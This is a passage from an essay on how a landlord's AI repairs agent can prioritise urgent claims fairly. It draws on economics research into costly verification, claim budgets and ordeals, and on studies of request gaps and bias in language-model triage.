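The argument assumes that everybody wants the same thing. A tenant who works on weekdays may prefer a visit on Saturday to one tomorrow, and the agent can believe her when she says so because she gains nothing by lying.

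It also assumes that people lie whenever it pays, but the experiments with dice and coins showed that most don't. Economists model this reluctance to lie as a cost of lying. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) cites a model by Kartik in which the cost rises with the square of the distance between the claim and the truth, so a large invention costs much more than a small exaggeration.

This kind of honesty can decline as more tenants get priority. Suppose a tenant would wait up to eight extra days to avoid lying. In the earlier model of the desk, when a tenth of tenants have priority, falsely claiming urgency would save her about six days, so she stays honest. When half have it, lying would save her ten days, so she lies too, which lengthens the ordinary wait for tenants who are more reluctant to lie. The laboratory results suggest that honesty would decline more slowly than this,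 since larger sums hardly changed how much people lied, but the participants weren't facing a month without a plumber.

### A default recipient and one check

When the landlord had one heater left, the agent planned to give it to the 81-year-old man unless a quick check confirmed the stronger claim from the newborn's home. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) proved that a rule of this form is the best possible under certain assumptions. There is one good, everybody wants it, and nobody pays for it. Each person knows how much benefit would come from giving it to her, but the operator can find out only by paying for a check, which is always right.

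The rule builds on simpler ones. If the heater goes to the household with the highest claim, everyone claims the maximum. If the agent always checks the highest claim and refuses liars, everyone tells the truth, but some checks cost more than the heater is worth to anybody. When every claim is below the cost of a check, the agent can skip the check and still give the heater to some household, since even a small benefit is better than none. Naming that household in advance saves more checks, because it gets the heater whenever all the others make weak claims, and the agent doesn't need to check its own claim in those cases.

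The final rule has a default household and a threshold. If no other household's claim exceeds the threshold, the default household gets the heater without a check. If one does, the agent checks the highest claim, including the default household's, and gives that household the heater if the claim is true.

To set the threshold, let t be the benefit to the default household, c the cost of a check, and v the benefit to the strongest rival after subtracting the cost of checking it. The threshold is the v at which

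E[t] = E[max(t − c, v)]

The left side is the average benefit from giving the default household the heater unchecked. The right side is the average benefit from finding out what that household needs and then choosing the better of the two. Suppose the heater would prevent between 0 and 20 units of harm, with all values equally likely, and a check costs 1.6 units. Then v is 6.4, so the agent should check only if a rival claims more than 8 units. If a check costs 3.6 units, the rival must claim more than 12. If a check costs 10 or more, the default household should always get the heater.

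Under this rule nobody gains by lying, even if they know what everyone else has claimed, because a false claim above the threshold fails the check and a claim below it changes nothing.

In the theory, the best default is often the person whose claim is hardest to check. As Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge, this gives people a reason to make their claims hard to check, and an operator who favours one person can look biased. A landlord can avoid both problems by making the default whoever is next under the posted rule. This loses nothing if the households look alike to the landlord beforehand, because they are then equally good defaults.

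The calculation also assumes that the landlord knows how benefits are distributed, which it won't in its first winter. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022) call this assumption unrealistic in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* and show that the default-recipient rule still holds without it. If the operator knows only the range of possible benefits for each person and plans for the worst case, the default should be the person with the highest guaranteed minimum benefit, and that minimum is the threshold. An engineer had already confirmed that the heater would prevent 15 units of harm in the old man's home, so a rival would have to claim more than 15 plus the cost of the check.

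Part of a claim may be uncheckable, such as how badly a family is coping with the cold. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that this part can't affect who gets the good, because if it did, everybody would report whatever helped most. The operator should instead assume that this part is average for people with the same checkable facts. The landlord's posted rule already does this by counting the thermostat reading and the baby's age and ignoring how desperate the message sounds.

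*Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (Chen and Li, 2026) extends the theory to a queue that people keep joining. When a place opens, it goes to the person with the highest claim, and the operator checks that claim only then, because an earlier check might be wasted if a stronger claim arrived later. If 40 tenants report dead boilers during a cold snap and five engineers are free, the agent should check the five claims it is about to serve. The operator also turns away people whose claims fall below a cutoff, which rises when demand grows or checks cost more. This part of the rule suits a landlord less well, because a landlord owes every tenant the repair.

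### The honesty condition

An operator with many places to give out, such as tomorrow's visits at the repairs desk, may not be able to check everyone who gets one. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024) studied this case in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, using work permits for skilled immigrants as their example.

Let P be the chance that a tenant with a true urgency claim gets a visit tomorrow, and let A be the chance that she gets it after a check. The floor, φ, is the service guaranteed to non-claimants (people in the queue who haven't claimed urgency) however many others claim. Here it is their chance of a visit tomorrow. If a tenant lies and the agent checks her, she gets no visit tomorrow. She benefits only if the agent serves her unchecked, which happens with probability P − A. If she makes no claim, her chance is at least φ. She therefore has no reason to lie if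 P − A ≤ φ, which rearranges to

A ≥ P − φ

The chance that a claimant is both checked and served must be at least the claimant's chance of service, P, minus the floor, φ. Dividing by P shows that the agent must check at least a fraction 1 − φ/P of the claims it grants.

If claimants have a 0.9 chance of a visit tomorrow and non-claimants have a floor of 0.3, A must be at least 0.6, so the agent has to check two in three granted claims. If the floor is raised to 0.6, the agent has to check only one in three. With no floor, it has to check them all. A floor saves checks because people who can expect decent service without claiming have less to gain from lying. It also has an ethical justification.

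Raising the floor leaves fewer visits for urgent homes. Suppose 100 tenants are waiting, 20 of them have urgent cases, and engineers can make 42 visits tomorrow. A floor of 0.3 uses 24 visits for the 80 other homes and leaves 18 for the urgent ones, a 0.9 chance each. The agent has to check 12 of those 18. A floor of 0.4 uses 32 visits and leaves ten for the urgent homes, so their chance falls to 0.5. The agent then needs to check only two claims, but eight more urgent homes stay cold tomorrow. A landlord should accept that trade only if checks are very expensive.

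The condition also depends on what happens to a liar who gets caught. In the theory, she loses her chance for that day. If the agent puts her back in the ordinary line with the same 0.3 chance as everybody else, she risks nothing by lying, and the agent has to check 95% of granted claims instead of 67%. There has to be a penalty, but losing one day's chance is enough.

Erlanson and Kleiner found that when checks are scarce, the best rule has two cutoffs and a lottery. In their example, three people compete for two places, the operator can make one check, and the benefit of a place to each person is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The cutoffs are about 0.35 and 0.45. A claim above 0.45 earns a place if it is among the top two. A claim between the cutoffs earns one only if it is the highest. Any remaining places go by lottery to the people left over, and the operator checks one of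 those who got a place because of their claim. The average total benefit is 1.223, compared with 1 for a pure lottery and 1.25 for an operator who knew everyone's true benefit, so a single check achieves almost 90% of the possible gain over a lottery.

Unlike the default-recipient rule, this one can fail if people know what others have claimed. A tenant who knows that two neighbours have much stronger claims has no chance of a visit if she is honest, so she may as well lie and hope that the agent checks somebody else. On the coldest night of the year, every tenant can guess that the others have strong claims. The landlord should reserve some visits for non-claimants instead of giving them whatever is left.

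Some goods, such as an engineer's hours, can be divided. Suppose two tenants each truthfully ask for four hours and the engineer has six. If the landlord divides the time in proportion to their claims, each gets three hours, but a tenant who asks for eight instead gets four. Under a rule called constrained equal awards, everyone gets the same amount unless she asked for less, so the tenant who asks for eight still gets three. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) proves, for a simple case with two possible claims per person and perfect checks, that this rule needs the fewest checks to keep people honest.

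### Taking the benefit back afterwards

At the repairs desk, the truth often comes out when the engineer arrives. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk studied an operator who learns the truth only after giving out the good and can then take back just a share c of its benefit. A successful liar keeps the remaining 1 − c. People with weak cases therefore stay honest only if

lowest chance of service ≥ (1 − c) × highest chance of service

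If the operator can take back half the benefit and the strongest claimants have a 0.9 chance, everyone else needs a chance of at least 0.45. The operator therefore has to guarantee people with weak cases a reasonable chance and limit the advantage of those with strong ones.

With many claimants, the best rule under these conditions is a shortlist. It includes everybody above a single threshold and a random selection of people below it, and the winner is drawn from it by lot. When penalties are weak, this gains little over a plain lottery. If benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a plain lottery picks somebody with an average benefit of 0.5. The formulas give an average of 0.59 for the shortlist when c is 0.5, and 0.76 when c is 0.9 and there are at least ten claimants.

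A landlord can raise c by telling the engineer to leave non-urgent jobs for their normal date. Suppose a tenant reports a dead boiler to get her dripping tap fixed sooner. If the engineer finds the boiler working but fixes the tap anyway, she gets everything she wanted and c is zero. If he leaves the tap for its normal date, c is close to one. The desk still loses a visit, but the next tenant has little reason to try the same thing. Clinics and helplines can't do this as easily, because by the time a doctor knows that the case wasn't urgent, the patient has had the appointment.

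Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, combined costly checks with limited penalties. Let Q be the share of granted claims that the operator checks. A liar's expected benefit is then P(1 − cQ), so honesty requires

Q ≥ (1 − φ/P) / c

The table applies this to claimants with a 0.9 chance of a visit.

| Share of the benefit a caught liar loses (c) | Claims to check with a floor of 0.3 | Claims to check with a floor of 0.6 |
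|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 83% | 42% |
| 50% | Checking every claim is not enough | 67% |

The value of c can also reflect a check that misses some lies. In the earlier example, a fifth of tenants with false claims could produce a convincing supporting letter. The check catches the other 80%, so c is 0.8 even if everyone caught loses the whole benefit.

Li also found that the best rule changes with the number of claimants. When there are few, the operator can give the good to whoever makes the strongest claim. As more people join, someone with a weak case has less chance if she is honest and more reason to lie. Beyond a certain number, limited penalties can't deter her, and the operator has to treat all strong claims alike and draw lots among them. A rule that keeps tenants honest when the queue is short may therefore fail as it grows.

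### What the theory leaves out

These models treat anyone who fails a check as a liar. In the letter example, one honest tenant in ten couldn't get a letter in time, and other honest tenants will report a dead boiler when the cause is a tripped switch. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their rule still works approximately if checks are almost perfect. If checks reveal nothing, the operator should ignore them and choose whoever has the highest expected benefit. The researchers call the range in between "more complex", and most real checks fall there. Honest people will sometimes be penalized, so the landlord should keep the penalty small and let the engineer waive it for a mistake. Michigan's fraud system did the opposite and fined people over mismatches in their records.

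The operator must also keep checking as promised. If checks deter lying, they find almost no lies, and after several months of this a manager will want to stop paying for them. Software can keep checking a fixed random share of claims for as long as its instructions require, but the manager can still change those instructions.

A check deters only people who expect it. Most tenants report a dead boiler once in several years, so they won't know how many claims the landlord checks. The landlord should publish the share it checks and what happens to tenants whose claims fail. Advice services, and AI assistants that file claims for their users, would eventually work out the share anyway.

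But if tenants dislike lying, a desk needs less checking than the theory prescribes. Suppose a tenant would give up a 0.2 chance of a visit tomorrow to avoid lying. This has the same effect as raising the floor by 0.2. With the original floor of 0.3, the agent then has to check 44% of granted claims, instead of 67%, to keep her honest.

Even 44% seems to conflict with the earlier finding that an overnight check on the newborn's claim is worth at most 0.16 units. That calculation counted only the chance of catching one false claim and left out the false claims that people don't make because they expect a check, which is how certificates worked in Sweden. The landlord can reconcile the two results by choosing checks that take almost no extra effort, such as reading the boiler's log or having the engineer record what he finds. Since an engineer visits every home that gets priority, the desk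 already checks every granted claim eventually. It mainly has to ensure that false claimants don't keep what they gained.

### A limited number of urgent claims

If the agent can't check whether a job is urgent, it can ask the tenant which of her jobs is more urgent. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, studied a scheme in which an operator makes many similar decisions involving the same people and gives each person a budget of claims that matches how often such cases occur. If a tenth of a tenant's jobs are urgent on average, she must label exactly a tenth of them urgent, so a label she uses on a dripping tap isn't available for a broken boiler. As the number of decisions grows, the share of false labels shrinks towards zero. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the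 paper, but the main result still holds.

The proof needs many decisions, and a household doesn't report many repairs. Suppose each of a tenant's jobs has a one-in-ten chance of being urgent, and she gets one urgent claim for every ten jobs. Over ten jobs, 35% of such tenants will have no urgent job and may use the claim on a minor one. Another 26% will have two or more urgent jobs and too few claims to cover them. Over 100 jobs these differences would largely even out, but few tenants will ever report that many.

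The scheme also assumes that the operator knows how often each person has urgent cases, and that one urgent case doesn't make the next more likely. A landlord rarely knows how often each household has urgent cases. If every household gets the same budget, a family with an old boiler and a sick child will use theirs up by December, while a healthy couple in a new flat will have claims to spare. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, studied what happens when one urgent case does make the next more likely. One of their examples is a hospital ward where patients enjoy a nurse's company whether or not they are in danger, and nurses must decide which calls to take seriously. The best rule gives each patient a number of visits "no questions asked". Each visit a patient takes uses one up, and the operator also adjusts the number when she declines one. For a while, the patient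 gets help exactly when she needs it, but eventually the nurse either always comes or never comes again, whatever the patient says. Even the best rule becomes less efficient when needs tend to last longer.

The budget should limit only the claims the agent accepts without evidence, because a landlord can't refuse to help a family with a cold baby when the mother has run out of claims. A tenant who has used up her budget can still get an emergency visit, but the agent first asks for a boiler log or a video call. This protects families with frequent emergencies, though they have to provide evidence more often than their neighbours.

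In a "karma" scheme, people earn claims by letting others go first. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes the basic version, in which people gain points when they give way and lose points when they take the resource. They can also bid points, so they can save them for when speed matters. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) gives an example in which two cars meet on the road and each driver has 9 points. The purple car's driver is in a hurry and bids 6, while the blue car's driver has time to spare and bids 2. The purple car goes first, and its driver ends up with 6 points and the other with 12. The blue car's driver can then outbid somebody else when in a hurry later. The total number of points stays the same, so the scheme can run indefinitely, and nobody can buy points, so wealth gives no advantage.

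Karma suits things people compete for every day, such as road space or charging points for electric cars. At a repairs desk, a new tenant would have no chance to earn points before her first emergency, and people with chronic problems would always be short of them. Bidding would also be a burden for someone already dealing with a leaking ceiling.

A claim budget still works when AI assistants write the messages, because a claim uses the same amount of the budget whoever writes it. An assistant might even help by reminding its user to save the claim for winter. But the operator must know which person is making each claim. A landlord knows this because it has a list of its tenants. If a public service opens an account for any email address, one person could claim under many names, as happened with the pandemic claims, where one person filed under about 250.

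### Effort as a price

In 1982 the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that a benefits programme can sometimes reach the right people by making applicants put up with an inconvenience, such as a long wait or a tedious form. People who need the benefit will accept the inconvenience, while others will decide it isn't worth the trouble. Economists call such a requirement an ordeal.

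Suppose, as before, that a day's wait does ten times as much harm in an urgent home as in others, and that priority saves about six days. Priority then spares the urgent home about 60 units of harm and any other home about 6. If the effort of claiming is equivalent to 10 units of harm for every home, only the urgent home will claim. For ten jobs, the total harm from waiting then falls from 120 units in arrival order to 69. Adding the 10 units for effort brings the total to 79, which is still 41 less than in arrival order.

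The result depends on the effort being about equally hard for everyone. If a long form imposes a burden of 70 units on the newborn's exhausted mother, she gives up, and the ordeal screens out the one household it was meant to identify. Closing US disability offices seems to have had a similar effect.

An ordeal, which makes people prove their need through effort, wastes that effort even when it sorts people correctly. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk cite work by Chakravarty and Kaplan that found conditions under which a plain lottery does better than any ordeal. Li describes a model by Patel and Urgan in which the best rule uses both ordeals and checks, and people below a certain level of need face neither.

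AI assistants make most ordeals of this kind ineffective. An assistant can fill in a form or wait on hold with almost no effort from its user, so the burden falls only on people who don't have one. Suppose five of the nine ordinary tenants use assistants to claim priority while the newborn's mother gives up. The total harm from waiting then rises to about 166 units, compared with 120 under arrival order with no priority lane. A landlord that responds to a surge of AI-written claims with a longer form can cause this outcome.

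An operator could make claiming urgency take time and effort again by requiring people to appear in person, since an assistant can't stand in line or stay at home for its user. But the burden would be heaviest for disabled people, carers and anyone who loses pay by missing a shift.

### Choosing between a quick remedy and a full one

The landlord can also offer something that is useful only if the claim is true. For example, the agent could offer a heater for the night to every tenant who reports a dead boiler, while keeping the repair in its ordinary place in the line. In the earlier example, the heater cut the harm of waiting from 20 units to 3 for the newborn's family. A tenant who lies about her boiler to get her tap fixed sooner would gain almost nothing, because she already has heat and the tap keeps its place in the line, so the agent doesn't need to check her claim.

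The same approach works for other faults if the landlord can remove the danger before making the full repair. An engineer can shut off a leaking pipe tonight and replace it next week, or board up a broken door and fit a new one later. The approach works less well when everybody would want the quick remedy, as they would want cash. The landlord should lend heaters and collect them afterwards, because even a tenant with a warm flat would want a heater they could keep.

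This choice can hurt people who can't afford to use the quick remedy. An electric heater is expensive to run, so a poor family may decline it and sit in the cold. The agent would be wrong to conclude that they weren't cold. The landlord should offer to pay for the electricity. Some households also need the full repair at once, for instance because a medical condition makes one heated room inadequate. The posted rule should still give them an emergency visit.

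Tenants can also choose how much to risk on a check. Pereyra and Silva (2020), in *Optimal object assignment mechanisms with imperfect type verification*, studied how to assign students to better and worse universities when an exam measures talent imperfectly. With one exam and one set of cutoffs, some weaker students get into the better university through luck. The best rule lets students choose a track before the exam. A riskier track raises the chance of getting into the better university but also of getting no place. Strong students choose the riskier track because they expect to do well. Hungary similarly offers a harder exam that can earn extra points.

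The landlord can penalize a false claim with a few days' delay, but no tenant should end up without a repair. Suppose a tenant can keep her ordinary place or ask for a visit tomorrow, which would save her 5.6 days. If she asks for the visit and the engineer finds no emergency, her other jobs move back by L days. If a false claim has a 10% chance of getting past the engineer, she expects to gain 0.1 × 5.6 = 0.56 days and lose 0.9 × L by lying, so she loses time on average if L is above about 0.6 days. A tenant whose boiler is really dead has little to fear, because the engineer will almost certainly confirm it. If half of false claims got past him, L would have to exceed 5.6 days, which is harsh on anyone who made an honest mistake.

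Tenants with intermittent faults lose most from this arrangement, because a boiler that fails every night may work when the engineer comes at noon. Anxious tenants may also choose the ordinary line when they should ask for the visit. The agent can reduce both problems by telling tenants that a fault they report in good faith won't count against them if the engineer finds any sign of it.

Both kinds of choice still work when tenants use AI assistants, because an assistant can't make a heater useful in a warm flat or break a working boiler. But an assistant that knows the terms can work out whether a tenant would gain by lying, and suggest the lie to thousands of tenants at once. The landlord should therefore set L for a claimant who has calculated the odds, even if most tenants would never think to.

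## Being fair to people who do not claim urgency

Checks, claim budgets and penalties apply only to tenants who say their case is urgent. When the newborn's family wrote to the repairs desk, eight other households were already waiting, and none had claimed urgency. The agent can't tell from this whether their cases can wait.

Many people who do not claim urgency will have none to claim, like the tenant with a dripping tap who is keeping to the posted rule. Another tenant may have a cold flat and an elderly father, and know that she could ask for an earlier visit, but hate making a fuss. Her neighbour may be just as cold and not know that the landlord ever makes exceptions. The tenant with the tap needs a limit on how far other people's claims can delay her. The landlord has to find out about the two cold homes.

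### Who asks

Li and Zafar (2023), in *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, found that male students at a large public university were 18.6% more likely than female students to have an instructor change a grade in their favour. In surveys, students and instructors reported that regrade requests were common and that men made more of them. In an experiment with real stakes, men were also willing to pay more for the chance to ask. If instructors misgrade men and women equally often, correcting only disputed grades leaves more of the women's grades wrong.

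*Extension request avoidance predicts greater time stress among women* (Whillans, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap in requests for more time. In one of its nine studies, Donnelly gave 103 business students a week to write a paper and told them they could email him for an extension without penalty. According to *Women are more reluctant than men to ask for deadline extensions* (Grabmeier, 2021), 36% of the men and 15% of the women asked. Ignorance can't explain the difference, because all the students knew they could ask. Inside Higher Ed reports that students who asked scored about eight percentage points higher, after allowing for their earlier grades, though they may also have differed in other ways.

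In related studies of working adults, women worried more than men about seeming incompetent, but concern about burdening their team and manager best predicted their discomfort with asking. A queue that rewards asking therefore works against people who think about everyone else in it. In *Experiences of caregivers of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a parent whose child got early access to a drug for the muscle-wasting disease had a similar concern, asking, "Are we taking a place for a child that might even die". That family had accepted the place, but another with the same worry might never apply.

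People also hide serious problems when speaking up would take nothing from anyone else. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed about 4,500 people, in two online samples, on depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% in one sample and 40.0% in the other had kept at least one from their clinician. More than 70% of those who withheld something gave embarrassment as a reason. A broken boiler is less embarrassing, but a tenant may have to mention an illness, or admit that she can't afford a heater, to explain why her repair is urgent. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* found that sicker patients were slightly more likely to withhold information.

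Others try to explain that their case is urgent but aren't understood. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, examined 74,564 visits for mental and behavioural problems at 15 American emergency departments. Nurses rated the urgency too low in 10.4% of visits where the preferred language was Spanish and 8.3% where it was English. After adjustment for age, hospital and other characteristics, the odds of a rating that was too low rather than correct were 31% higher for the Spanish group. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that clinicians' bias and underuse of interpreters may be among the causes. Their measure of the correct rating depends partly on the care each child later received, so unequal treatment later in the visit could also distort the comparison.

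### What the overtaken tenant can complain about

If the posted rule is arrival order and the agent moves the newborn's family up, the tenant with the dripping tap can complain that the landlord broke its promise. She can also say that nobody considered her case, because the agent read one household's account of its troubles and never asked the other eight whether they also had a baby in a cold home.

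A rule that allows exceptions resolves the complaint about the promise, but not the one about her case. According to *Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa*, a basic principle of fair allocation is that similar cases get similar treatment and any difference needs a relevant reason. Sending a message is not a relevant reason, because a flat is just as cold whether or not the tenant writes about it.

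The landlord might reply that a real emergency outweighs many small delays. Moving the family forward shortens its wait by 5.6 days and delays each of the other households by 0.7 days. If we compare the family with each household separately, nobody else's complaint is as serious as that of a baby spending a week in the cold. This is a good reply for one true emergency, and most tenants with a dripping tap would probably accept it.

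The justification for exceptions gets weaker as they accumulate, because the same tenant can lose 0.7 days many times. After eight exceptions, she has waited an extra 5.6 days. That may still be less serious than the baby's wait, but the landlord has to justify her total delay, and judging each exception separately leaves that total out.

The reply also depends on the other eight cases being minor. In the earlier example, a long form deterred three of the ten tenants with urgent cases, leaving them among the 90 who claimed nothing. Eight tenants picked at random from those 90 would include at least one urgent case about a quarter of the time. In that event, the agent would have moved one cold household ahead of another that had waited longer.

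Tenants who kept quiet didn't necessarily accept the delay, even if anyone could have claimed urgency. Some may not have known about exceptions, and the tenant with the tap could have claimed urgency only by lying. The landlord depends on tenants' restraint, so it would be unfair to hold that restraint against them. The landlord can reasonably treat a tenant as having accepted the delay only after asking every tenant directly and hearing from that tenant that nothing is urgent.

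### One household in view

The newborn's mother can tell the agent about the baby's cough and the frost inside the window, but the agent sees the other eight households only as job numbers, if it sees them at all.

In the Carnegie Council talk *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom describes an experiment by Daniel Batson. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a fictional dying child who was low on a waiting list for treatment to ease her pain. The children ahead of her had waited longer and were in even greater need. Of the participants told to try to feel what she was going through, three-quarters wanted to move her up. In a low-empathy group, one-third did, according to Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016).

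A named person will not necessarily be favored over an anonymous crowd. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known experiment with 2,003 people and found no support for psychologists' long-held belief that people give more to an identified victim than to an unidentified one. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records another failed replication from the same year. Both studies concerned giving to victims, not places in a queue. Even if a name alone has little effect, an appeal to imagine somebody's suffering may have a large one, and many urgency claims contain such an appeal.

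Language models also respond much more to the cause of a claimant's hardship than to the claimant's name. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical costs or education, varying the cause of the hardship and the race and gender that the name suggested. The cause had roughly ten times as much effect as the name. Models favoured people whose hardship had an outside cause over people who had, for example, lost a job through drinking. That preference is a judgement about who deserves help, and a rule about urgency should not include it.

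Lukk also found that the models favoured ethnic minorities when rating requests one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking requests side by side. So the landlord can't make the agent fair just by showing it everyone's messages. Before it makes an exception, the agent should see each job it would delay, how long that tenant has waited and which signs from the posted rule she reported, but it doesn't need her name or personal history.

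### Announcing the exception to the queue

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed accountability for reasonableness, a way to judge whether limits on health care are fair. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* summarises its four conditions. Decisions must rest on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. The decisions and reasons must be public, people must be able to challenge them, and somebody must make sure that the other three conditions are met.

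The publicity condition requires making reasons public. *Who decides who goes first?* quotes Daniels and Sabin as meaning it for "important limit-setting decisions", so applying it to one boiler stretches it. But it suggests a useful test for an exception, which is whether the landlord could send the reason for it to everyone in the queue.

"We put a home with no heating and a young baby ahead of you, and would do the same for you" passes the test. "We put a tenant ahead of you because she wrote four times" fails, because the other tenants would have no reason to accept it and would have an incentive to write more often themselves. An agent that puts a tenant ahead because her message is emotional would also fail if the landlord had to describe honestly what it did.

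Publishing the reasons will teach some tenants what to say, and false claims may rise. But a reason that works only while few people know it favours tenants who have a well-informed neighbour or an adviser. The landlord can deal with the extra false claims by checking facts and taking back whatever people gain by lying.

Privacy limits what the landlord can announce, because in a block of nine flats everybody will know which household has the newborn. So the landlord should publish its reasons for making exceptions in advance, in general terms, and later report only the totals.

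Reasons that nobody writes down are hard to challenge. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examined a programme to manage waiting times in Ontario. Most of the programme's expert panels used similar reasons, but they did not try to spell them out or apply them consistently, and the public had no part in the decisions. Nobody could tell whether the public would have accepted the experts' reasons.

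The agent should also write to the households it delays. It could say, "An emergency has moved your visit from Tuesday to Wednesday. Has anything got worse since you reported the fault?" The tenant learns why she is waiting, and if her home has become dangerous, she can say so without starting a complaint.

### Asking everyone the same questions

The agent should ask every tenant who reports a fault about all the signs of urgency in the posted rule, such as the room temperature and who lives in the home, regardless of how the tenant words the report. Tenants then don't have to decide whether they deserve special treatment. Asking "Is it urgent?" would work poorly, because the answer again depends on how willing the tenant is to push for priority.

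Asking everyone will produce more false answers as well as more true ones. Suppose, in the earlier model of the desk, that when tenants have to volunteer, seven of the ten urgent homes in every 100 get priority, along with three that are not urgent. The total harm from waiting is then 86 units per ten jobs. If asking everyone brings in all ten urgent homes and ten that are not urgent, the harm falls to 70, close to the 69 under perfect sorting. Even if 30 homes got priority falsely, the harm would be only 72. But the average wait in the ordinary line would then be 9.8 days instead of 6.9, so the landlord still needs to check some answers to protect the people in that line.

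Some tenants won't answer a question that embarrasses them. The agent can ask whether anyone at home has an illness that cold makes worse, and accept "yes" without asking which one.

It should also offer to use the tenant's own language. *Interpretation Services in a Canadian Emergency Department* (Jimal, Chaplin and Walker, 2022) covers 37,500 emergency and urgent-care visits by patients who preferred a language other than English. The hospital's telephone interpreting service was used in only 118 of those visits, or 0.31%. Some of these patients surely spoke good English, but many others must have managed without help that was available by phone.

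A language barrier doesn't always lower a person's priority. *Telephone triage utilization among patients with limited English proficiency* studied a phone line staffed by nurses using computer guidance. The nurses advised patients who needed an interpreter to seek more urgent care 49.4% of the time, compared with 39.0% for patients who spoke English well. Sicker callers or more cautious nurses could explain this, though the difference remained after adjustment for other illnesses. But patients who needed an interpreter followed the advice less often, 60.9% of the time compared with 69.4%. At the repairs desk, the agent should make sure a tenant has understood when the engineer is coming and can be at home.

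Asking everyone the same questions doesn't help if the agent treats the same answers differently. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three models on the same neurological symptoms, changing only the patient's stated age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room in 96.7% of runs for a 25-year-old man and 6.7% for a 25-year-old woman. The gap disappeared for patients aged 65.

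Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five older models with physicians. They altered the gender or tone of patients' descriptions, for example by making the language more emotional. Because some changes might have altered the medical facts, they also separately analysed the cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after. On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by 13.0, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. Newer models may do better, and a landlord can test its agent by running the same repair reports through it with different names and tones and checking that each report's category stays the same.

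### Using records and publishing the route

The landlord may already know that a tenant is 81, or that her boiler failed twice last winter. The agent should look for such facts before it schedules any job. US disability hearing offices often failed to do this for homeless claimants.

Records should only raise a job's priority, never lower it, because a tenant with someone vulnerable at home may not have told the landlord. Records also go out of date, so if the file lists a toddler, the agent should ask whether the child still lives there and is still under five. Tenants should know that the landlord uses their records to set priority.

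No list of questions will cover every reason for an earlier visit. The tenant whose insulin was in the fridge when her kitchen sockets failed needs to know that she can give a reason the list leaves out, and how to do it.

It seems to matter that this is an official route. Whillans and colleagues looked at an online university where every student could take four 24-hour extensions a semester by filling in a form. There, 24% of the women and 25% of the men requested at least one. These were different students from the ones in Donnelly's class, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence, but an experiment among the nine studies found the same. In it, the researchers reminded some students that they could email the instructor for more time and told others that a school-wide policy allowed it. Overall, they found that formal processes reduced the gender gap.

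The landlord should therefore describe the route in the message that confirms each repair, and say that every tenant is entitled to use it. A line on a website would mainly reach people who already look for exceptions.

### Limiting how far anyone can be overtaken

Even if the agent asks good questions, it will miss some homes that need urgent repairs, and the tenant with the dripping tap could still be passed over repeatedly. The landlord can limit her wait by letting jobs gain priority as they age. Each day a job waits adds one point, an accepted urgency claim adds 10 points once, and the engineer goes to the job with the most points.

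Suppose she reports her tap on 1 March. On 8 March another tenant reports a fault, and the agent accepts a claim of urgency. On 12 March the tap has 11 points and the other job has 4 + 10 = 14, so the other job goes first. On 13 March a third tenant reports a fault, and the agent accepts a claim of urgency for that too. The next day the third tenant's job has 1 + 10 = 11 points and the tap has 13, so the tap goes first. Both jobs gain a point a day, so the third tenant's job will never overtake the tap.

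In general, let the ordinary job arrive on day a and the urgent one on day b. On any later day T, the urgent job is ahead only if

(T − b) + 10 > T − a

T cancels, leaving b − a < 10, so nobody who arrives more than ten days after her can overtake her, however long the queue gets or however many people claim urgency. If the points are equal, the older job goes first. The rule treats every accepted claim as if it had arrived ten days earlier.

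The floor also limits her average wait. She waits for the work already in line when she reports the fault, which averages 6.3 days at the repairs desk, and for any work accepted as urgent that arrives in the next ten days. If half of tenants have accepted claims, they bring in 0.45 days of work per day, so they add at most 4.5 days and her average wait is at most 10.8 days. If nine in ten have them, it is at most 14.4 days, compared with 33 under strict priority. An urgent home that never claimed gets the same protection. Claimants wait longer as a result, with their average rising from 3.3 days to at least 5.4 when nine in ten tenants have priority. Since a claim then gains less, the floor also makes lying less tempting.

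Ten points can be too few when the backlog is long. If routine jobs already wait 20 days, a family with a new urgent claim would wait behind every job more than ten days old. The landlord should therefore keep emergencies and jobs with a fixed date outside the points system, and meet the 24-hour limit for emergencies. Points suit less urgent claims, such as one from two healthy adults without hot water. They don't guarantee a date, because the line may already be long when a tenant joins it, so the landlord still needs the 28-day limit for routine jobs.

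### A ledger of delay

Each time the agent makes an exception, it should record the reason, which jobs it delayed and by how many days. For the newborn's family, the entry would list eight jobs delayed by 0.7 days each, or 5.6 days in total. The engineer later adds whether the claim was true. The agent can also total each household's delays across all exceptions and alert the repairs manager when a household's total passes, say, three days.

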